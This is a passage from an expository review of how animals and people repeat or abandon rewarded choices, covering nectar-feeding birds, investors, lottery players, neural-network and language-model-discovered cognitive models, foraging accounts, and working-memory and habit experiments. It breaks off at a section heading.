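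The case for an evolved habit is stronger in nectar-feeding birds. In *An evolved spatial memory bias in a nectar-feeding bird?*, Burke and Fulham (2003) studied regent honeyeaters, an Australian species, that had hatched and grown up in captivity. The birds generally avoided a place where they had found food ten minutes earlier but returned to it after three hours, which is roughly how long the flowers they feed on in the wild take to refill. These birds had never fed from those flowers, so they can't have learned the timing from them. An urge to explore would explain avoidance that fades with time, but not a preference for the old place. In *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?*, Burke (2014) reports that after the long delay the honeyeaters learned to return to the place more easily than to avoid it.

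The type of food also matters. Sulikowski and Burke studied noisy miners, which eat both nectar and insects, in *Food-specific spatial memory biases in an omnivorous bird*. According to Burke, the miners showed the win-shift bias when the reward was nectar but not when it was an invertebrate, although the tasks were otherwise identical. This is close to the comparison missing from the hummingbird study, because changing the reward changed the birds' tendency to leave.

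Sulikowski and Burke (2012), in *Win shifting in nectarivorous birds*, asked whether birds that fail to return to rewarded places have simply not learned that returning gets them food. Each trial with miners and rainbow lorikeets had a search phase, in which the bird found food in some places, and a test phase, in which it had to avoid those places or return to them. Birds trained on the return rule tended to revisit rewarded places during the search phase, even if they failed to do so in the test. They had apparently learned the rule but were holding back from using it. If so, the bias lies in how the birds choose, not in what they learn, and choice data alone usually can't distinguish the two.

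Not every nectar feeder tends to leave a source that has just fed it. In *Win shift and win stay learning in the rainbow lorikeet*, captive-reared lorikeets, which also eat other foods, showed no bias toward shifting or staying at short or long delays. In *Serial reversal learning in nectar-feeding bats*, Chidambaram, Wintergerst and colleagues (2024) gave 14 wild-caught bats in Costa Rica a choice between a flower that never ran out and one that gave nothing. The bats chose the rewarding flower on 54.5% of their first ten visits, 92.1% of the next ten and 99.3% of the last ten before the two flowers swapped roles. Before the experiment, the researchers had made the bats alternate between the flowers, partly to counteract a natural tendency to return to a flower that had fed them.

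### Trading after sharp price changes

Investors, too, often give up what has just paid them, although a share doesn't need time to refill. Nevo and Erev took their hypothesis that surprise makes people reconsider from the stock market. Jonathan Karpoff's survey *The Relation Between Price Changes and Trading Volume* (1987) had found that more shares change hands when prices move sharply in either direction, as the hypothesis would predict.

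A theory in which surprised owners sell explains trading only if other people want to buy at the same time. The laboratory fourfold pattern would produce both buyers and sellers, because people who missed a rare gain moved towards the gamble while people who received it moved away. If 100 owners and 100 onlookers behaved like Nevo and Erev's students, a +10 would produce 40 would-be sellers and 23 would-be buyers, compared with 21 and 6 after a −1. At an unchanged price, at most 23 shares could change hands after the +10, compared with 6 after the −1.

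But Karpoff's evidence is a weak test of this idea. Most of the studies he surveyed compared trading with the price change over the same period, so they don't show that the price moved first, and heavy buying can push a price up. Karpoff also found that trading in shares is heavier when prices rise than when they fall by the same amount. Surprise measured by size alone doesn't predict this difference. Karpoff attributed it to the cost of selling short, which means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less.

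Economists usually explain the link between prices and trading by what investors know and want. News can both move a price and prompt trades, without the price change causing the trades. Investors may also interpret the same news differently. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, found that trading rises when companies announce their earnings, even if the price hardly moves. A reaction to surprising payoffs can't explain that rise, because the shares' owners have gained or lost almost nothing.

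Some investors trade for reasons that don't involve learning. Someone who wants half her savings in shares might start with £100 in shares and £100 in bonds. If the shares rise by 20%, she has to sell £10 of them to get back to half. She has sold part of a winner without changing her opinion of it. Investors who borrowed to buy shares may also have to sell if prices fall sharply.

Records of individual accounts are more informative than market totals because they show who owned what. In *All That Glitters* (2008), Barber and Odean found that individual investors tend to be net buyers of shares that had an extreme gain or loss the day before. This resembles the laboratory result for people who only saw a rare payoff, but Barber and Odean have a simpler explanation. They argue that investors have thousands of shares to choose from and buy those that catch their attention. When selling, most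 investors choose only from the few shares they already own.

### Why investors sell their winning shares

The disposition effect, which Shefrin and Statman named in 1985, is the field finding that looks most like negative recency. Investors are more willing to sell shares that have gained value since purchase than shares that have lost value.

Terrance Odean measured investors' tendency to sell winning stocks more readily than losing ones in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), using 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. On each day that an investor sold something, he counted the stocks in the account that were above their purchase price and those that were below it, and noted which were sold. Investors sold 14.8% of the stocks that had gained and 9.8% of those that had lost. In December they sold losing stocks more readily, because losses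 reduce a tax bill.

Better knowledge of the shares' prospects doesn't seem to explain the investors' choices. Over the following year, the winners they sold beat the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Rebalancing, as in the £10 example, doesn't explain the result either, since the effect remained when Odean looked only at investors who sold their whole holding of a share.

Surprise should make people sell losers as well as winners, so the disposition effect on its own fits the surprise hypothesis badly. In *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2012) considered the size of each gain or loss, not only its direction. The chance of selling was lowest near the purchase price and rose as the price moved away in either direction, especially when the investor had bought recently. It rose more steeply for gains, which is why a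 simple comparison of winners and losers shows the disposition effect. Large losses therefore do lead people to sell, much as the surprise hypothesis predicts. Ben-David and Hirshleifer suggest instead that large price changes lead investors to revise their beliefs about a share, and the account records can't separate this explanation from surprise.

A more basic problem with treating such a sale as leaving after a reward is that an investor whose share has risen has only a gain on paper until she sells. In a bandit task, the person has already received the payoff when they choose again. For the investor, the rewarded action may be the whole trade, from purchase to sale, and repeating it would then mean buying the share again later.

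Strahilevitz, Odean and Barber (2011) found in *Once Burned, Twice Shy* that investors were more likely to buy back a share they had sold at a profit than one they had sold at a loss. They also preferred shares whose price had fallen since they sold them, perhaps because buying back at a higher price would make them regret selling. So the same investor can seem to abandon what pays when a researcher studies her sales, but to repeat it when the researcher studies her later purchases.

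### Lottery numbers and lucky shops

Private information can't explain lottery players' choices, since no player can know anything useful about the next draw. In *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play*, Clotfelter and Cook (1993) studied a daily Maryland game in which players bet on a three-digit number. The amount of money bet on a number fell sharply just after it won and took several months to return to its earlier level.

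The title gives their explanation, and laboratory work has found similar expectations that an outcome is less likely to come up again soon. But everyone who bet on the number the day it was drawn won, so the fall could come partly from winners leaving the number, as people do after a +10, and partly from other players avoiding it because they think it is less likely to be drawn again soon. Totals for each number can't separate the two effects. A reaction to surprise that lasts a trial or two would hardly explain a recovery that takes months, though, so beliefs about the draw must explain a good part of the pattern.

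In Maryland's lottery, the prize is fixed and every number has the same chance of winning, so players lose nothing by avoiding numbers that won recently. In New Jersey's version, winners share a pool, so a number pays more when fewer people bet on it. Dek Terrell's *A Test of the Gambler's Fallacy* (1994) found that New Jersey players also avoided recent winning numbers, though less strongly than Maryland players did. Numbers that won again within a week paid roughly a third more than usual, but this figure is imprecise because such repeats are rare.

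Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran (2016), in *Predicting Lotto Numbers*, followed individual players of the Danish lotto. On average, the players bet less on numbers drawn the week before but more on numbers that had come up often in recent weeks, even though each draw was independent.

By contrast, Guryan and Kearney found in *Gambling at Lucky Stores* (2008) that after a Texas shop sold a winning ticket for a large prize, its sales of tickets for that game rose by 12% to 38% in the following week, relative to other shops. The increase lasted for up to 40 weeks, even though a ticket has the same chance of winning wherever people buy it.

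The extra customers' behavior resembles the law of effect, although almost none of them had won anything. They had heard that somebody else won, so the prize was much more like a forgone payoff than an obtained one. The delta rule and the surprise hypothesis make the same prediction about forgone gains, so the shops' sales don't favor either account. Publicity may also have played a part, since a shop that sells a winning ticket usually publicizes it.

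### Savers and share subscribers who repeat what paid

Studies of people's own gains over longer periods clearly support positive recency. Kaustia and Knüpfer (2008), in *Do Investors Overweight Personal Experience?*, studied Finnish investors who subscribed to initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors whose earlier subscriptions had earned high returns were more likely to subscribe again. Investors with different personal results responded differently to the same market, so general enthusiasm for new shares doesn't explain this.

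*Reinforcement Learning and Savings Behavior* (2009), by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, found a similar pattern in American workplace pensions. Employees whose savings had earned higher or steadier returns raised their saving rate more than their colleagues did. The response to steadiness would fit a model in which surprise makes a reward less valuable, but also an ordinary dislike of risk. Choi and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including market-wide events and rational learning about one's own investing skill.

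Neither study could assign the returns at random. Indian share offerings come closer to an experiment, because a lottery decides which small investors receive shares when too many apply. In *Learning from Noise*, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2021) compared the winners and losers of these lotteries. Investors who won shares that then rose were more likely than the losers to apply for later offerings, and those whose shares fell were less likely. They should have learned nothing from a difference produced by chance, but their behavior changed in the direction that a delta rule predicts.

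These results contradict the switching after a +10 less directly than they seem to. An investor may wait weeks or months for the next offering, rather than choosing again seconds after a gamble pays. A reaction that lasts one or two choices could fade in that time without appearing in the records. Most of the gains in these studies were also ordinary, and people in the laboratory tend to repeat choices that bring ordinary gains too. A field test of the +10 result would need a record of every choice each person made, with randomly assigned payoffs and rare large gains.

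## Large datasets and models learned from behaviour

Online experiments can record every choice and payoff for hundreds of people at a time, whereas the field records are incomplete. With that much data, researchers can fit a model that assumes almost nothing about how people learn, and use it to find out how much behaviour the standard models fail to predict.

### Measuring how much is predictable

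The flexible model is usually a recurrent neural network. After each trial, it combines the latest choice and reward with a set of numbers carried over from the previous trial, and produces a probability for each option on the next trial. Researchers adjust the network's many settings to give high probabilities to the choices people actually made, not to win points.

A neural network fitted to people's choices can represent almost any relation between a person's past and her next choice, so its accuracy on new people estimates how predictable people are. A psychological model that is much less accurate must be missing some pattern in the choices. To find the pattern, researchers give the network a restriction that a theory implies and fit it again. If accuracy drops, the restriction is wrong, at least for that task.

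*Using deep learning to predict human decisions* describes an earlier use of an unrestricted network on a four-option bandit task. Eckstein and colleagues built a series of models between an unrestricted network and the standard reinforcement-learning model. The 862 people in their four-option task made 617,871 valid choices, in blocks of 150 trials, and saw only the payoff of the option they chose. Each option's average payoff typically drifted by two or three points a trial, and individual payoffs varied around that average by about four points.

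The researchers trained every model on data from 690 people, used another 86 to choose settings such as network size, and scored the models on the remaining 86. A flexible model therefore couldn't score better by memorising the quirks of the people it was trained on.

Eckstein and colleagues define accuracy as the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people made, not the share of choices it predicted correctly. A model that gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two such choices would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

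| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement-learning model | Latest reward and the option's old value, by the delta rule | 60.6% |
| Any update rule | Latest reward and the option's old value, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| Other options included | The same, plus the values of the other three options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory | Latest reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
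| Unrestricted network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

Removing the restrictions on the update rule improved the score by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). At least in this task, there seems to be no better formula for combining the latest reward with the old estimate. Models in which surprise speeds up later learning did slightly better than the best standard model but also fell far short of the unrestricted network. Scores improved substantially only when the model could use more information than a single running estimate of the chosen option.

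In the standard delta-rule model, an option's value both records its past rewards and drives choice. The model with a separate memory separates these functions. It turns the latest reward directly into a value, without calculating a prediction error, and its memory determines how strongly a given reward counts.

Eckstein and colleagues found that some parts of the fitted memory tracked the last few rewards and others tracked the whole block. A large reward slightly increased the model's sensitivity to later rewards, and a small one slightly reduced it. The same payoff produced a lower value early in a block than later, which would make people explore at first and then settle down. The effect of an unusual run of rewards could last for several dozen trials. The model's sensitivity to rewards also predicted how quickly people responded, although the researchers hadn't trained the model on response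 times.

The memory model still treats all four options alike, lets the values of unchosen options fade at a steady rate, and processes rewards separately from the sequence of actions. These restrictions did not measurably reduce its accuracy. But the unrestricted network's lead over the standard model grew with more training data, so 68.3% may underestimate how predictable people are, and the choices that remain unpredicted can't simply be put down to randomness.

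### A preference for rising rewards

In these data, a larger latest reward still made people more likely to repeat their choice, which is the delta rule's most basic prediction. Their behaviour departed from the rule in how the reward before that one affected their choice.

Eckstein and colleagues found that, with the latest reward held fixed, people were more likely to choose an option again if the earlier reward had been lower. The delta rule predicts the opposite, because older rewards still add to an option's value. Suppose one person chooses an option twice in a row and receives 60 points and then 70, while another receives 80 and then 70. With a learning rate of α = 0.3, the earlier reward has a weight of 0.21, so the option is worth 4.2 points more to the second person, who should be more likely to choose it again.

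They suggest that people behave as if a recent rise will continue. In this task that would be a mistake, because the average payoffs have no momentum. For an option that someone has been choosing for a while, the best forecast of the next payoff puts a weight of about 0.48 on the latest payoff, 0.24 on the one before, and smaller weights on older payoffs. This is very close to a delta rule with a learning rate of one half. By this forecast, the person who received 80 and then 70 should expect almost 5 points more next time than the person who received 60 and then 70.

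The model with a free update rule did not learn to value a reward more when the old estimate was low, although it could have, and its simulated choices showed the same wrong pattern as the standard model's. This is probably because the model keeps only one number per option, and a low number can't easily make the next reward more attractive while also making the option itself less attractive. The model that included the other options' values and the memory model both reproduced the human preference.

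Selection could also produce this pattern. The analysis only includes people who stayed after the earlier reward, and those who stay after a poor reward may be unusually persistent. For example, half of a group might repeat any choice 95% of the time, while the other half repeat a choice 90% of the time after a high reward and 30% after a low one. Nobody's choice in this group would depend on the reward before last.

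Of the people who stayed after a low reward, 76% will be the persistent type, compared with 51% of those who stayed after a high one. If everyone's next reward is low, those whose earlier reward was low will stay again 79% of the time, and those whose earlier reward was high will stay 63% of the time. A researcher who pooled everyone's data would conclude that people dislike falling rewards.

This matters because Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to all participants. A network with a good memory can use someone's earlier choices to detect whether she is persistent and adjust its predictions, without capturing anything new about how each person learns. The best standard model cannot do this if it uses the same settings for everybody. Eckstein and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation for the memory model's lead, but they accept that some of their conclusions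 may still reflect a mixture of differences between people and learning within each person.

### Long repeats and tours of all four options

People's choices also formed patterns that the simpler models rarely produced. On average, people chose the same option 6.9 times in a row. In simulations, these runs averaged 4.5 choices for models with a free update rule, 5.5 for those that also used the other options' values, and 7.5 for those with separate memory. Only the last figure was not reliably different from the human average.

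Between these long runs, people often chose each of the four options once in four consecutive trials. They did this 5.4 times on average, compared with 2.7 for the model with a free update rule and 4.6 for the memory model. People who repeat their choices as often as these participants would produce few such cycles unless their switches came close together, even though four random choices have a 9% chance of all being different. Eckstein and colleagues interpret the pattern as long periods of choosing the option that seems best, interrupted by brief, systematic checks of the others.

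Someone who completes a cycle through the four options leaves three of them after one try each. If one of those three paid well, she shifted after a win, but she may have been planning to try all four anyway. Counting how often people leave after a good payoff would therefore mix these planned departures with the reaction to a rare gain that Nevo and Erev studied. Their random payoffs avoid this problem.

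Boredom might also have produced some of these cycles. The participants did try to do well, since their rewards were above the level expected from random choice in 4,085 of 4,134 blocks. But they earned a flat £12 an hour, so exploring could lose them points but not money, and a group paid by the point might explore less. The researchers also told them after each block how their score compared with the best possible score and with random choice, which may have encouraged some to experiment.

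### Programs that a language model wrote

A neural network can predict people's choices well without showing how they make them. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem by searching for models written as short computer programs. The preprint shares three authors with the four-option study and uses the same human data.

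Their method uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs that predict the next choice. It keeps the programs that predict well and rewrites them again, for up to 100,000 steps. The resulting programs are accurate but long and repetitive, so the language model then simplifies them, and the method discards any version whose accuracy falls below a set minimum. The researchers used half of the subjects in each dataset to find the programs and the other half to evaluate them. They fitted the programs' parameters separately to each person wherever the data allowed.

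On the human data, the most accurate programs scored 5.8 percentage points above the best hand-written model and 0.9 points below the best neural network. Many of the simplified programs were easy to read. Those simplified under the lowest accuracy floor were on average simpler than the hand-written models by a standard measure of code complexity, and almost all of them across the five datasets still predicted better.

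When the researchers automatically removed parts of the human programs' code to see what mattered, they found that a simpler rule could replace what had seemed to be a prediction-error update of the chosen option's value. The latest reward completely overwrites the old value, which is equivalent to a delta rule with a learning rate of 1. The values of the unchosen options move gradually towards an average of recent rewards, whichever options produced them.

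In an example with invented settings, all the options and the average start at 50. After each reward, the average moves 30% of the way towards the reward, and then each unchosen option moves 20% of the way towards the average.

| Rewards from the same option | Value of that option | Value of each other option | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, then 70 | 70 | 52.1 | 17.9 |
| 80, then 70 | 70 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

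The earlier reward no longer affects the value of the option that produced it, but it has raised the value of the alternatives. Someone who received 80 and then 70 is therefore more likely to leave than someone who received 60 and then 70, because they expect more from the other options. This is the same preference for rising rewards, but it doesn't require a belief that the trend will continue.

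Kasenberg and colleagues tested the prediction that older rewards promote switching. They used a regression to estimate how each of the last ten rewards affected the next choice, separately for rewards from the current option and from other options. For the current option, the latest reward made people more likely to stay, while rewards from two to ten trials back made them more likely to switch. A program that the researchers assembled by hand from the discovered parts showed the same pattern, but the hand-written model didn't.

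The simulated choices came from models with separate parameters for each person, and the hand-written model still failed to produce the effect. The whole pattern is therefore less likely to come from mixing persistent people with responsive ones. However, a person's persistence may vary over time, with phases of sticking with one option regardless of its rewards. Those phases could make older rewards appear to promote switching.

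The test also used the same dataset that had produced the programs. The search didn't target the regression result, so the result could have turned out differently, but a new experiment would be much stronger evidence. An experimenter could set two payoffs from the same option, randomly giving 60 or 80 on the first trial and always giving 70 on the second. Some people would switch to another option after the first payoff, and the results would then depend on who stayed, so the experimenter would also have to make everyone choose that option twice before letting them choose freely.

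A second prediction came from how two of the simplified programs handled perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action. In most hand-written models, this tendency builds up as the person keeps taking the action and then fades gradually. In these programs, a single different choice could wipe it out. Kasenberg and colleagues counted how often people went straight back to an option after choosing it several times in a row and then switching once. The chance of going back rose with the length of the run up to about five choices, then fell. In the hand-written model, it kept rising.

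The combined program's fit to this second pattern is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose its forgetting rule partly for how well it reproduced the pattern. The human pattern is still a problem for the hand-written model. Kasenberg and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that may not match what the brain does, and say new kinds of experiment would test them best.

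The overwriting rule can't explain why people leave the gamble after a rare +10. It would set the gamble's value to +10 right after the win and to −1 after an ordinary loss, so it predicts even stronger positive recency than a delta rule with a lower learning rate.

### Rats, flies and monkeys

The same search produced very different programs for four sets of animal data. The improvements over the hand-written models were also much smaller. They were about half a percentage point for rats and flies choosing between two options and for monkeys choosing among three, and 1.4 points for rats in a more complicated task. The human task had four options and payoffs on a 100-point scale, so a model could err in many more ways than in a task where each choice is either rewarded or not. The smaller improvements therefore don't necessarily mean that animals are closer to ideal reinforcement learners.

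For rats choosing between two ports, the programs contained several learning processes that influenced each other, whereas the earlier model kept them independent. For flies choosing between two smells in a maze, the programs used a prediction error but changed the learning rate as the session went on. In the most accurate programs, the learning rate for a smell depended on how often the fly had recently chosen it.

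The monkeys chose among three pictures, and the experimenters occasionally replaced one with a new picture. Earlier models treated novelty as a bonus added to the new picture's starting value. These models predicted less initial interest in new pictures than the monkeys showed, because the bonus had to fade at the same rate as anything else learned about rewards. Eight of the nine simplified programs avoided this problem by tracking novelty separately from value. A monkey might therefore leave a picture that had just brought a reward because a new one had appeared, without having learned anything bad about the old one.

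The more complicated rat task, a two-step task, shows how an animal can sensibly switch actions after a reward. Each of two actions led to its own usual outcome with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise to the other action's usual outcome. The chance of a reward depended only on the outcome. Suppose a rat takes the left action, gets the outcome that normally follows the right one, and finds a reward. Under a simple delta rule for actions, it would go left again. A rat that understands the task should go right, because the right action is four times as likely as the left to lead to the rewarded outcome.

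Kasenberg and colleagues found that they could usually remove the part of the programs that credited rewards directly to actions, with little or no loss of accuracy. So these rats seem to have used what they knew about where each action led. A reward can make such an animal less likely to repeat the action that came before it, even though the animal is pursuing rewards and learning from prediction errors. This doesn't explain the +10 gamble, where the win comes directly from the chosen option and there is no other route to it.

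### Networks small enough to describe one animal

Fitting a separate network to each person avoids the problem of using one model for everybody, but it requires a lot of data. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) reduced the amount needed by using networks that carry only a few numbers from one trial to the next, often one to four. A simple reinforcement learner with two options carries two numbers, one value for each option, so the two kinds of model are easy to compare.

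In tasks performed by monkeys, rats and mice, these networks predicted choices better than every hand-written model that tracked the same number of values. The researchers tried more than 30 such models, including ones that made ideal use of the rules of the task. In most of the animal tasks, larger networks did no better than those that tracked only one or two values. The animals' behaviour was therefore simple, but the standard equations didn't describe it correctly. The fitted networks showed patterns such as varying learning rates and perseveration that depended on the animal's current preferences.

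Ji-An and colleagues tested whether small neural networks predict choices better than simple models only because the networks have dozens of adjustable settings. They simulated animals that followed reinforcement-learning or Bayesian rules. The networks predicted the simulated choices about as well as the rules that had generated them, but no better. The networks' advantage with real animals is therefore good evidence that the hand-written models have the wrong form.

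This result need not conflict with the four-option study, in which a free update rule brought no improvement, because the networks in the two studies had different kinds of freedom. Eckstein and colleagues' model with a free update rule had to keep one value per option and handle rewards separately from actions. Ji-An and colleagues' networks could use their few numbers for anything and let rewards and actions interact.

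Even these networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, far more than most human experiments provide, before they outperformed the standard models. To reduce this number, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on data from all subjects, with a label for each subject, and then trained a small network to reproduce its predictions for a single subject. For one example mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

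With this method, small networks also predicted choices better than the standard models in three human tasks, including a four-option task with drifting payoffs and 918 participants. Predicting people took more complex models than predicting the animals, and networks carrying 5 to 20 numbers did best. The large network learned from everybody, so each small network partly reflects other people's behaviour and is a less independent description of one person than a network trained only on that person's choices.

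### Deciding whether to stay or leave

The models so far differ in how they represent the value a person places on each option, but they all assume that she compares options. Ecologists often describe foraging animals differently. A bird feeds in one bush until it yields too little food, then looks for another. It doesn't need to know what the other bushes contain. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) asked whether people do the same in ordinary bandit tasks.

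In the first experiment, 258 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards and earned two cents for every ace. The proportion of aces in each deck changed unpredictably. People strongly preferred to repeat a choice that had just paid, a pattern called positive recency. They stayed with the same deck 93% of the time after an ace and 61% after a worthless card.

Zid and colleagues then tested whether these decisions depended on the deck people had just used, the other deck, or both. A higher chance of an ace in the current deck reliably made 118 of 254 people more likely to stay. A higher chance in the other deck reliably made only 11 more likely to leave, and just three showed both effects. The researchers conclude that people largely ignored the unchosen option. That is a fair description of the averages, but the test wasn't very sensitive for individuals. More than half of the participants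 showed no reliable effect of the current deck either, which isn't good evidence that they ignored it.

The overall pattern of switching is another test. Someone who compares options should hesitate most when two are about equally good, whether both are rich or both are poor. Someone who leaves when the current option falls below an acceptable level should switch often when both are poor and rarely when both are rich. People switched less in rich periods than in poor ones, and their choices were closer to the second pattern but didn't match it perfectly.

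The foraging model that Zid and colleagues propose keeps the reward prediction error from the standard theory but drops the comparison between options. It uses the delta rule to update a single number, the value of staying with the current option, and compares that number with a fixed threshold. If the value falls below the threshold, the person switches to another option chosen at random and forgets the old value.

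The foraging model predicted choices better than the standard model in all five experiments. The preprint, *Humans forage for reward in reinforcement learning tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2024), gives the full fits for the first experiment. When these fits are converted into the kind of score used for the four-option study, the simplest foraging model scores 73.7% and the simplest standard model 72.1%. Adding a tendency to repeat past choices (perseveration) to both models raises the scores to 74.6% and 74.3%. Much of the original difference therefore came from the standard model's failure to repeat choices often enough. The remaining advantage was small, and it was barely significant in a comparison across individuals.

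Other evidence in the preprint favours the foraging model more clearly. Four people chose the same deck 300 times in a row, so the researchers left them out when fitting the models. In simulations, the foraging model would produce at least four such people in about 11% of experiments of this size, and the standard model almost never would. Perhaps these people had stopped paying attention, although they had passed a practice round that required them to switch at least twice.

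Zid and colleagues also ran an experiment with 95 people in which the two decks' chances of winning always added up to one, so anyone who knew how good the current deck was could work out the value of the other. The foraging model still predicted choices better. In the first experiment, however, simulated choosers that compared options earned more than simulated foragers, so people seem to have used a strategy that earned them less. They were paid for every win, so the lack of payment in the four-option study can't be the only reason people depart from the standard model.

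The foraging account and the overwriting program are similar. If the values of all the unchosen options drift towards the average recent reward, comparing options eventually comes down to comparing the latest reward with that average. This is roughly a decision to stay or leave, with a threshold that rises when recent rewards have been high. Zid and colleagues' model uses a fixed threshold, and it doesn't produce the preference for rising rewards because the value of staying is a running average, which a larger earlier reward can only raise.

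Neither version as it stands explains why people left the gamble after winning +10. A +10 raises the value of staying, so a forager should be less likely to leave after it than after a −1. To predict leaving, the win would have to raise the threshold by more than it raises the value of staying. A model that ignores the other option also doesn't explain why people on the safe option moved towards the gamble after seeing the +10 they had missed.

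## Experiments that separate memory and habit from reward learning

A person who wins on a slot machine and plays it again may have raised her estimate of its value, but she may just remember that it paid last time, or have a habit of playing it. In a two-option bandit task, value, memory and habit usually lead to the same choice, so even a very large dataset may not show which produced it. In 2012 the psychologists Anne Collins and Michael Frank tackled this problem with a task that overloads people's memory in some blocks but not in others.

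### Learning two pictures or six

In each block of the task, people learn which of three keys goes with each of two to six pictures. They see a picture, such as a cat, press a key, and find out whether they were correct. They know that each picture has one correct key, which stays the same throughout the block. The pictures are shown in mixed order, 10 to 15 times each.

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind for a short time. With two pictures, people can easily remember what happened when they last saw the cat. With six, they have more to remember and usually wait longer to see the cat again.

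A delta rule has no such limit. If it keeps a separate estimate for each combination of picture and key, it makes ten updates when the cat appears ten times, however many other pictures there are. It therefore predicts that people learn each picture equally fast in small and large sets.

People learn small sets of pictures almost at once and large sets gradually. Collins and Frank (2018), in *Within- and across-trial dynamics of human EEG reveal cooperative interplay*, also found that their 40 participants made more errors when more trials had passed since a picture last appeared, especially in large sets. Set size and delay both mattered less later in the block. Collins and Frank concluded that people rely on working memory at first and then increasingly on a slower process, which the two researchers took to be reinforcement learning.

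### Which mistake people make again

Collins later questioned whether the slower process learns from rewards at all. Her 2025 study analysed seven datasets covering 594 people, including 300 aged 8 to 30 and 49 patients with schizophrenia. She had helped collect much of this data for earlier studies that explained it with working memory and reinforcement learning. Feedback was always truthful in six of the datasets and sometimes misleading in the seventh.

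With three keys, each picture has two possible mistakes. Suppose the cat's correct key is C, and a participant has already pressed A twice and B never. If they get the cat wrong again, they should be more likely to press B than A, provided they learned anything from being told that A was incorrect. For every error, Collins counted how often the participant had already made that mistake with the same picture and how often they had made the other one.

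Overall, people tended to avoid the mistake they had made more often (t above 4 in all six datasets with truthful feedback). A t-value of 4 means an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations in the smallest of these datasets (26 people) and about 0.2 in the largest (300 people).

This tendency weakened as the sets grew. In four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, people making an error in those sets no longer reliably avoided the mistake they had made more often. In two datasets the effect reversed late in learning, so that people with large sets tended to repeat their more frequent mistake (t above 4.4). If everyone contributed to that comparison, the reversal was at least a quarter of a standard deviation in the dataset of 300 people and half a standard deviation in the dataset of 85.

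The reversal is the most direct evidence against a reward learner, but it appears in only two datasets, one with many children and one with schizophrenia patients. In the other datasets, people only stopped avoiding old mistakes. Random pressing would also have that effect, but Collins points out that enough random pressing to explain the errors would have made people much less accurate than they were.

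### The memory and the habit

To explain the errors, Collins combined a model of working memory with a slow process. The memory holds a number W for each combination of picture and key, and each number starts at 1/3, the chance of guessing correctly. After a correct answer, W for that picture and key becomes 1. After a mistake, it falls by a fraction δ of its value:

W becomes W − δW

All the other numbers then drift back towards 1/3, which represents forgetting:

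W becomes W + φ(1/3 − W)

Here δ and φ lie between 0 and 1. If the slow process is an ordinary reward learner, it follows the delta rule, with r = 1 for a correct answer and r = 0 for a mistake. Collins also tried versions in which a mistake counts as a reward somewhere between 0 and 1. To her surprise, the best value was 1, the same as for a correct answer. With H for the strength of the habit and α again for the learning rate, the rule is then

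H becomes H + α(1 − H)

This process strengthens whatever the person did, right or wrong, so she calls it habit-like. It resembles the choice kernel described earlier, except that it tracks choices separately for each picture. A habit of pressing A for the cat doesn't make the person more likely to press A for the dog.

Each process turns its numbers into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, and the model mixes the two sets of probabilities. The memory's share is

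w = ρ × min(1, K/n)

where n is the number of pictures, K is how many the person can hold in mind, and ρ is her general reliance on memory. With K = 3 and ρ = 0.9, memory has a share of 90% in a set of three pictures and 45% in a set of six.

An invented example shows why the errors matter. A person has seen the cat once, pressed A and learned that this was wrong. When the cat returns, her memory rules out A completely and leaves B and C equally likely. The slow process has α = 0.1 and β = 25, the value of β that Collins used. The table gives the chance that her next press, if wrong, is A again.

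| Slow process | Set of three | Set of six |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | 4% | 18% |
| Reward learner that ignores mistakes | 6% | 31% |
| Habit | 14% | 57% |

Someone with no preference between the two mistakes would repeat the old one, A, 50% of the time. A reward learner always stays below 50%, even if it learns nothing from mistakes, because memory still makes the person less likely to choose A. Reaching 50% requires something that offsets this effect, and habit does so by strengthening A after the mistake.

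The model combining memory and habit fitted best in all six datasets with truthful feedback, on a score that penalises extra parameters. Collins also tried adding forgetting to the reward learner, allowing for a preference for one key regardless of the picture, and switching the memory off entirely whenever a set exceeded its capacity. None of these changes reproduced the pattern of errors.

A model with memory, habit and a reward learner did reproduce it but scored worse than a model with only memory and habit. The evidence for a habit is therefore stronger than the evidence that people have no slow reward learning.

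In Collins's best-fitting model for truthful feedback, a single parameter can reduce how much both the memory and the habit learn from mistakes. A mistake then strengthens the habit less than a correct answer does, but never weakens the habit. Her description of the habit as ignoring outcomes is therefore slightly too strong.

### When feedback is sometimes wrong

A delta rule is good at averaging over many outcomes, but people have little reason to do that when feedback is truthful. In the seventh dataset, 34 people learned sets of three or six pictures with less reliable feedback. The correct key produced positive feedback with probability 0.92 in some blocks and 0.77 in others, and a wrong key produced negative feedback with the same probability. People still learned small sets faster, and the model that combined memory and habit again fitted best.

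But the memory in this version has an adjustable learning rate, so it can average over several trials. Collins acknowledges that it amounts to a reinforcement-learning rule with forgetting, and she required it to have more weight in sets of three than in sets of six. The result suggests that the process that learns from rewards here forgets and has limited capacity, but it doesn't show that people learn without a delta rule.

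### Two poor learners that do well together

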